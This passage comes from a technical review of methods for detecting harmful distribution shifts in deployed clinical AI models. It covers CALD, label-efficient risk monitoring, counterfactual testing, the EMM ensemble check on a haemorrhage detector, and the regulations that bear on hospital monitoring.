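Nearest neighbour, MMD and Mahalanobis distance all exceeded 90% on every dataset. On the diabetes data they separated the batches perfectly, although the model had become slightly more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues write that all five detectors reached 90%, but in their figures energy fell short on one dataset and softmax confidence on three. Their limit of 4.8 points comes from the statistical uncertainty of the accuracy estimates, and a hospital might well consider a loss of 4.4 points harmful.

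They explain the mismatch with an identity. Let $e$ be 1 for a case the model gets wrong and 0 for a case it gets right, and let $r$ be how many times more common that case is after the shift. Averaged over the original data,

$$\text{loss of accuracy}=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-1)\,e\big]$$

Only cases with $e=1$ contribute, so accuracy falls when the shift makes the cases the model gets wrong more common. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are adults, with an error rate of 5%, and half are children, with an error rate of 15%. The overall error rate is 10%. If adults become 90% of patients, it falls to 6%, and if children become 90%, it rises to 14%. The population changes by the same amount in both cases, so a monitor that measures only the size of the change gives the same result for both. The identity does not cover unseen classes, because it requires every kind of new case to have been possible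 in the original data.

Nguyen and colleagues propose CALD, a monitor meant to react mainly to harmful shifts. It briefly retrains the model's output layers to contradict the model's own predictions on the new batch while still classifying a set of labelled familiar cases correctly. If the new batch is also familiar, these two goals conflict and the loss on the labelled cases stays high. The goals interfere less when the batch lies elsewhere in the embedding, so this loss falls further, and CALD raises an alarm when it is unusually low.

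With the better of the two models tested, CALD detected at least 99% of shifted batches on six of the seven datasets with a harmful shift, and 71% on the seventh, heart disease. It raised far fewer false alarms than a nearest-neighbour monitor, which almost always flagged five of the seven harmless shifts. But on the diabetes data, CALD raised false alarms for 92% of the shifted batches with one model and for all of them with the other. These results are somewhat optimistic because the team chose the learning rate for each dataset using batches they knew had shifted. CALD also needs access to the model's weights, which a vendor may not provide.

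### Asking a separate question with each test

Dolin and colleagues propose dividing the problem into separate statistical tests, each of which compares data from before and after deployment.

| Question | What the test compares | Recent labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Have the inputs changed? | Inputs and patient characteristics | No |
| Has the relation between input and diagnosis changed? | Inputs together with correct labels | Yes |
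| Has performance fallen by more than a set margin? | Performance before and after | Yes |
| Is performance below a required minimum? | Recent performance and the minimum | Yes |
| Are errors now concentrated in other patients? | Inputs together with whether each prediction was right | Yes |

The last test can find a problem that an average hides. If a model becomes worse for children and better for adults, its overall accuracy may stay the same while the errors move from one group to the other. For the third test, the hospital has to decide in advance how large a loss it will tolerate. If $M_0$ and $M_1$ are the performance before and after deployment and $\tau$ is the margin, the test raises an alarm only when the data are strong evidence that

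$$M_0-M_1>\tau$$

Detecting a fall in accuracy takes many labelled cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 85% with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a hospital needs about 540 labelled cases from each period, even with a margin of zero. With a margin of two points, it needs about 1,500 from each. Dolin and colleagues suggest labelling the most informative cases, or using substitutes for labels such as billing codes and laboratory results. They warn that these substitutes contain errors and may become less reliable over time.

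### Monitoring with a few labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many labels guessed by a second model. With $n$ labelled cases and $N$ unlabelled ones, the simplest version of their estimate of the error rate is

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde e_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(e_i-\tilde e_i\big)$$

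Here $e$ is 1 if the deployed model disagrees with the true label, and $\tilde e$ is 1 if it disagrees with the guessed label. Suppose the error rate measured against the guessed labels is 12% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, it is 10% against the guessed labels and 14% against the true labels. The guessed labels therefore give an error rate 4 points too low, and the corrected estimate is 16%. The corrected estimate is right on average however poor the second model is, but a poor second model makes it less precise, so the alarm comes later.

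The monitor averages these estimates over all the time since deployment and calculates a lower confidence bound, $L_t$. It raises an alarm when

$$L_t>U_0+\epsilon$$

where $U_0$ is an upper bound on the original error rate and $\epsilon$ is the tolerated increase. If $U_0$ is 11% and the hospital tolerates 5 points, the alarm starts when $L_t$ passes 16%. The bounds remain valid however often someone checks them. In the experiments, the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 25%, which is high for a single test but covers the whole life of the monitor. A hospital could choose a lower limit and accept slower alarms.

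Zhang and colleagues tested the method on everyday photographs with gradually increasing noise. At each step, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images. The true average error rate crossed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760. With the labelled images alone, the alarm came at about step 800, and a method without any recent labels gave no alarm during the experiment. Adding the unlabelled images brought the alarm forward by about 40 steps, or 640 images, but about 2,560 images still passed after the error rate crossed the limit and before the alarm. The method also gave earlier alarms than labels alone when a small medical language model gradually received more non-medical questions.

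Averaging over the whole period since deployment can delay an alarm further. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for 1,000 steps and then 20%, and the alarm limit is 15%. The average reaches the limit only after another 1,000 steps, even if every label is available. Restarting the average from time to time would shorten the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

The labelled cases must also be a random sample of current cases. Hospitals often learn the correct answer for patients whose predictions looked doubtful or who needed more tests, and the model may make more errors on these patients. Estimates based on them could therefore cause a false alarm. A hospital would need to have experts review a random selection of cases and wait for their labels.

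### Reproducing the change on labelled data

If there are no recent labels, engineers can recreate the change in older, labelled cases. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) stress in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the right way to do this depends on what caused the change.

If the mix of patients has changed, the engineers can re-estimate the model's accuracy by giving more weight to earlier labelled cases of the kinds that are now more common. Suppose a model is right for 92% of adults and 80% of children, and the share of children rises from 10% to 40%. Reweighting lowers the expected accuracy from 90.8% to 87.2%. This assumes that the model is as accurate for today's children and adults as it was for those in the earlier data.

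A fault that alters the recordings leaves the patients and their diagnoses unchanged, so engineers can add the same fault to older recordings, run the model again and compare its answers with the known labels. Bomatter and Gouk in effect did this when they doubled the sampling rate of labelled EEGs.

Leest and colleagues show the effect of assuming the wrong cause for a change. Their model predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They simulated customers becoming less active and, separately, a database fault that replaced the activity of half the customers with zeros. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method for data faults is optimal transport, which matches new cases to labelled older ones and assumes that their labels have not changed.

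| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Reweight the older cases | Match as a data fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate when the change had the cause it assumes, but worse than doing nothing when the change had the other cause. When both causes were present, neither method helped. Leest and colleagues therefore use records from the data pipeline, such as failed database joins, to identify faults, and then reproduce the faults and the population change together. In tests with simulated faults, this generally improved the estimates. For EEG, the equivalent records might include the filter settings, sampling rate and electrode list of each recording, but faults that leave no record would remain a problem.

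The same approach can estimate how much accuracy a repair would restore, which helps engineers decide what to fix first. It cannot estimate accuracy on an unseen disease, because the older data contain no labelled cases of it to reweight or alter.

### Changes that the inputs cannot reveal

Some changes don't affect the inputs. If a hospital adopts new diagnostic criteria, the same EEGs get the same mistrust scores as before, so no test of those scores can reveal the model's new mistakes, no matter how long the window is.

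Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested a combination of label-free monitors on about 590,000 card transactions. Together they detected every simulated change that affected the inputs, but they missed a change that altered which transactions were fraudulent and left the inputs the same. The data are financial, but the result follows from how the test works, so it applies equally to medicine.

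The average confidence of a well-calibrated model can be used to estimate its accuracy, so a fall in confidence could serve as a warning without labels. Solozobov points out that this depends on the model staying calibrated, and that a change in the relation between input and outcome typically makes the estimate too optimistic. Confidence can also mislead when the inputs change. In the EEG seizure test, it was usually higher for the other hospitals' clips, so a monitor based on average confidence would probably have shown an improvement.

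Outputs and mistrust scores can reveal a change in how common a disease is only if the disease shows clearly enough in the input. If seizures become twice as common, the detector will receive more clips with seizure activity and its outputs will shift. But if the model cannot distinguish a condition from normal recordings, an increase in that condition changes neither its outputs nor its mistrust scores, although the model misses more cases. Only labels from later tests or expert review would reveal the increase.

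## Acting on flags in clinical practice

Responses to a flag differ in how much harm they do if it is a false alarm. Sending one EEG to a specialist takes some of the specialist's time, but retraining a working model because of a false alarm may make it worse for every later patient. Staff therefore need stronger evidence for responses that are harder to undo.

| Response | When it fits | Evidence needed first |
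|---|---|---|
| Withhold the prediction | The usual procedure works without it | A mistrust score above a threshold tested on local cases |
| Refer the case to a clinician | Someone can review it in time | The same, and enough staff for the expected number of flags |
| Inspect recent cases together | Flags cluster, or a stream alarm goes off | The site, equipment and patient group of each case |
| Repair the input | A fault or new setting has altered the recordings | A cause that engineers can find or reproduce |
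| Recalibrate | The model ranks cases well but its probabilities are wrong | A random sample of recent labelled cases |
| Retrain | The training data lacked the cases that the model gets wrong | Labelled examples of them, and separate test cases of old and new kinds |
| Withdraw the model | Performance is below a required minimum | Labelled cases that show this, or a serious failure with no safe workaround |

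Withholding a prediction is safe only if somebody still reviews the case. Nobody reviewed the sounds that the wearable cough monitor discarded.

Inspecting cases together can reveal a cause that no single case would show. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies. In one, the team linked differences in false positives to scanner manufacturers and image artefacts. Other teams responded to problems by changing which scans went to the model, arranging second readings or replacing the model. In another study, a model's probabilities became less accurate while its ranking of patients stayed fairly stable. Recalibration suits that pattern better than retraining does.

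Labels can also be misleading if clinicians have acted on the model's predictions. Suppose a model identifies 100 patients as likely to develop sepsis, 60 of whom would develop it without treatment, and early treatment prevents half of those cases. Only 30 patients then develop sepsis, so the model appears to have been right about 30 patients rather than 60. If engineers retrain it on these outcomes, it will learn to give similar patients a lower risk, and those patients may miss treatment that would have protected them. El Arab and colleagues describe a study in which monitoring that accounted for this feedback could avoid harmful retraining.

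A stream alarm may not detect a model that performs badly from its first day. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) describes a COVID-19 detector whose AUROC was above 95% on public datasets but about 70% in hospital use. It stayed between 66% and 74% over 19 weeks, so an alarm that compared later weeks with earlier ones might not have gone off. To decide whether to withdraw such a model, a hospital needs labelled cases and a minimum standard set in advance.

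A hospital can withdraw a model temporarily by running it in shadow mode, where the model keeps producing outputs but clinicians don't see them. It can check a corrected version the same way before anyone relies on it. With a closed commercial product, the hospital can take most of these steps itself, but it needs access to the product's probabilities to recalibrate it and needs the vendor to retrain it.

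### Editing the reference set after false flags

Bhaskhar and colleagues suggest adding wrongly flagged samples to TRUST-LAPSE's reference set. This can suppress true warnings as well as false ones, because the similarity half of the score depends on the single closest reference sample.

Suppose a hospital starts using an adult seizure detector on children. With the sign corrected, the mistrust score is the normalised distance multiplied by 1 minus the similarity. A child's clip with a distance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.4 has a score of 0.48, so the system flags it because the score is above the threshold of 0.3. A neurologist confirms that the prediction was right, and staff add the clip to the reference set. The detector then misclassifies another child's clip, which has the same distance but a similarity of 0.95 to the added clip. Its score is 0.04, so the system accepts the wrong prediction.

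This is a realistic danger because a detector tends to confuse recordings with similar embeddings. A harmless rhythmic EEG misclassified as a seizure probably has an embedding close to those of real seizures. Adding correctly detected seizures from children could therefore lower the mistrust scores of the false alarms that resemble them.

A hospital can measure how many true warnings an edit loses by keeping a fixed test set of known errors and unfamiliar cases and rerunning the score on it after each edit. Staff may decide to keep an edit that removes 50 false flags and loses one of 40 true warnings, but they should reverse it if it loses 15. They should also review a random sample of the cases that the edit would newly accept, since the cases that prompted the complaint are already known to be right. The hospital can keep running the original reference set in the background to record how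 far the incoming data have moved.

### A second opinion on a commercial product

TRUST-LAPSE needs embeddings, which many purchased products do not provide. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, present a score that needs only the product's final answer. Their Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) checks software that looks for intracranial haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull, on CT scans of the head. It works as follows:

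1. The team trains five neural networks with different architectures to detect haemorrhage. They used 18,370 labelled scans from a public competition.
2. Each new scan goes both to the commercial product and to the five networks.
3. The software counts how many networks give the same yes-or-no answer as the product.
4. The radiologist sees whether this agreement is a reason for increased, similar or decreased confidence in the product's answer.

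If $\hat y(x)$ is the product's answer for scan $x$ and $\hat y_j(x)$ is the answer of network $j$, the agreement is

$$a(x)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_j(x)=\hat y(x)\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. With four matching answers, the agreement is 80%.

If all five networks agree with the product, confidence in its result is increased, whether or not it reports a haemorrhage. When the product reports a haemorrhage, 60% or 80% agreement means similar confidence, and anything lower is a flag. When it reports no haemorrhage, the case is flagged only if all five networks disagree.

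Fang and colleagues tested EMM on 2,919 scans from Stanford, of which 1,315 showed a haemorrhage. They used it to monitor a commercial product cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and an open-source detector. The table shows the number of scans in each group for the commercial product.

| Product's answer | Right, all five agree | Right, not all agree | Wrong, not all agree | Wrong, all five agree |
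|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | 632 | 151 | 39 | 21 |
| No haemorrhage | 847 | 697 | 415 | 117 |

These counts imply that the product missed 532 of the 1,315 haemorrhages, or 40%, and raised only 60 false alarms. If radiologists gave extra attention to every scan without full agreement, they would review 1,302 scans, 45% of the total, and catch 454 of the 592 errors. The thresholds the team chose flag far fewer scans but catch fewer errors.

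### How many errors the flags would catch

Fang and colleagues compared the gain in accuracy with the rate of false alarms when 30%, 15% or 5% of patients have a haemorrhage. At 5%, they report a relative gain of 38% and a false-alarm rate of 0.14% for positive answers, compared with a gain of 0.41% and a false-alarm rate of 1.4% for negative answers. They conclude that flags on positive answers are worthwhile at all three levels, but flags on negative answers are worthwhile only at 30%.

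These percentages are hard to compare because the gain is relative to the accuracy of the positive or negative answers alone, while the false-alarm rate appears to be a share of all scans. Converting both into approximate counts per 1,000 scans changes the comparison.

| Patients with a haemorrhage | False positives corrected | Needless reviews of positive answers | Missed haemorrhages found | Needless reviews of negative answers |
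|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
| 15% | 10 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

At 5%, reviewing about 18 flagged negative answers would find four missed haemorrhages. A hospital might reasonably accept this, because a missed haemorrhage can kill a patient and a needless review takes a few minutes. Comparing the two percentages directly makes the exchange look poor because it leaves out this difference in harm.

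The larger weakness is that many missed haemorrhages get no flag. By the same calculation, all five networks disagreed with the product on about 19% of the haemorrhages it missed. They all agreed with it on a slightly larger share, 22%, so the radiologist would have seen a signal of increased confidence in a wrong answer.

The unanimous errors mostly involved very faint haemorrhages or features that looked like haemorrhage. The product and the networks can easily make the same mistake on such scans. They may also share training data, but the vendor has not disclosed what it used. In a smaller set of 281 scans with detailed labels, agreement when a haemorrhage was present depended mainly on the volume of blood, and was higher for larger haemorrhages.

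The gains in the table also assume that radiologists always correct a flagged error. The study did not have radiologists read the scans both with and without EMM, so it does not measure how many errors they would have corrected when flagged or found without a flag. The team chose the thresholds after examining the product's accuracy at each level of agreement, apparently on the same scans, so results on new scans may be worse.

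### What each score needs from the vendor

EMM avoids the need for access to the product's internals, but the hospital has to supply much more itself.

| Score | What the product must provide | What the hospital or its supplier must have |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | Class probabilities | Local cases for setting a threshold |
| TRUST-LAPSE and other embedding-based scores | Embeddings of new cases | A reference set, or summaries of one |
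| SITN, the generative score tested on EEG | Nothing | Data like the classifier's training data, and time to train a generative model |
| EMM | The final answer | Thousands of labelled scans for the same task, and several trained networks |

Fang and colleagues found that more training data generally helped, but the benefit began to level off after about 10,000 scans. Four or five networks worked better than fewer. A hospital monitoring ten products would need a separate set of networks for each task. The team expects language models to make this easier by extracting labels from radiology reports.

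The scores also detect different things. An embedding-based score can flag a scan because it differs from the training data. EMM checks the product's prediction using networks trained for the same task, so it has no label for an unseen class. Given a stroke scan, five networks trained to separate Alzheimer's from normal brains might disagree and produce a useful flag, but they might also all choose "normal".

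### How people respond to a displayed score

A correct flag helps only if the clinician responds to it. In a user study of health applications, researchers converted OOD scores, including the Mahalanobis distance, into a readable confidence score. This score helped participants rely only on high-scoring results when making a medical decision. Disregarding low-scoring results improves decisions only if they are wrong more often than high-scoring ones.

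Studies of ordinary model confidence give mixed results. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested a breast cancer tool and found that when the tool's confidence was low, users trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer to reach a diagnosis. High confidence raised trust only slightly. Spending extra time on a doubtful case is reasonable, but much of that time is wasted if most flags are false.

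*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that clinicians trusted high-confidence and low-confidence predictions about equally, with average ratings of 6.95 and 6.96. Their trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the model's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they didn't. This is a problem for any trust score because when the clinician and the model both mistake a melanoma for a harmless mole, a low score may be the only warning, and the clinician's agreement with the model makes that warning easier to ignore.

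Trust ratings are also an incomplete measure of success. A hospital that tests a score should count how often a flag leads a clinician to correct a wrong prediction and how often it leads them to reject a right one.

### How much monitoring hospitals do

Conteh and colleagues write that only 58.1% of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their models after implementation in 2024. The figure comes from *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed an American Hospital Association survey.

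The 58.1% figure probably has a narrower meaning than the review gives it. It matches the share of hospitals using predictive AI that evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after implementation, so it leaves out hospitals without predictive AI and those that monitored only a few models. In the same survey, 79% of hospitals that used predictive AI evaluated or monitored at least some of their models, and another 18% did not know whether they did. Since roughly seven in ten hospitals used predictive AI, about four in ten of all US hospitals evaluated or monitored all or most of their models.

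Even this may overstate how closely hospitals watch their models, because the survey combined "evaluation" with "monitoring" and a single check after installation could count. The survey also focused on models in electronic health records, many of which predict risks such as sepsis or readmission, so its results may not apply to image classifiers.

Some hospitals would struggle to ask for the access that a trust score needs because they are unsure who developed their models. Huang and colleagues found that the share of such hospitals rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025. Of these, 73% got the tools only from sources other than their health record vendor. Monitoring an image classifier may therefore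 require an agreement with a separate company.

### What the rules require

Conteh and colleagues describe US oversight as split between several agencies, with none responsible for a model throughout its life. The FDA evaluates medical devices before they reach the market. It also accepts predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how it will modify a model and check the result. Such a plan could cover retraining after a confirmed shift, but Conteh and colleagues say that these plans and other US mechanisms for oversight after authorisation are still in early implementation. A separate federal rule requires health record software to provide information about its predictive tools.

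The European Union's AI Act is more explicit. As Conteh and colleagues summarise it, the act classes most medical AI as high-risk and requires an assessment before such a system reaches the market, followed by continuing monitoring and incident reports. It places duties on both the system's provider and the organisation that uses it. These take effect in stages, so a hospital has to check which ones already apply to its products.

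The review mentions no requirement in either system for a trust score on single predictions. A company could therefore monitor average performance and report incidents without warning clinicians about any individual scan.

*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, May 2026), a Stanford policy brief, recommends that policymakers consider requiring vendors to enable performance monitoring as a condition of deployment. Because vendors are often reluctant to reveal how their models work, the brief suggests that an independent body oversee the monitoring. In radiology, the American College of Radiology could include monitoring in the accreditation process it is developing for AI.

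People who helped develop EMM wrote the brief, so they have an interest in EMM's adoption. They also report that its performance differed by gender, age and race. If a rule required monitoring but did not require testing the monitor in each group, some patients could be left with less reliable warnings than others.

### Whether trust scores have helped patients

No study described here shows that a trust score improved patients' outcomes in live use. El Arab and colleagues reviewed broader evidence on how teams evaluate and monitor clinical AI after development. Their search through February 2026 found 1,214 records, and 18 studies met their criteria. Only a few of these monitored a system in live or near-live use, mostly in radiology and in wealthy countries, and none was a prospective trial of an intervention. The review excluded preprints and did not systematically search vendors' reports,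 so it may have missed evidence.

Trials of the clinical models themselves do not fill this gap. Conteh and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a sepsis prediction algorithm in which deaths in hospital fell from 21.3% to 9.0%. That result does not show whether a second score marking some of the algorithm's predictions as doubtful would have saved more patients or delayed their treatment.

A trial of EMM could answer that question for haemorrhage detection. Radiologists would use the same commercial product for every patient but see the agreement score for only a random half. The researchers would compare missed haemorrhages, time to treatment and deaths between the two groups. They would also need to count cases in which full agreement led a radiologist to accept a wrong answer.
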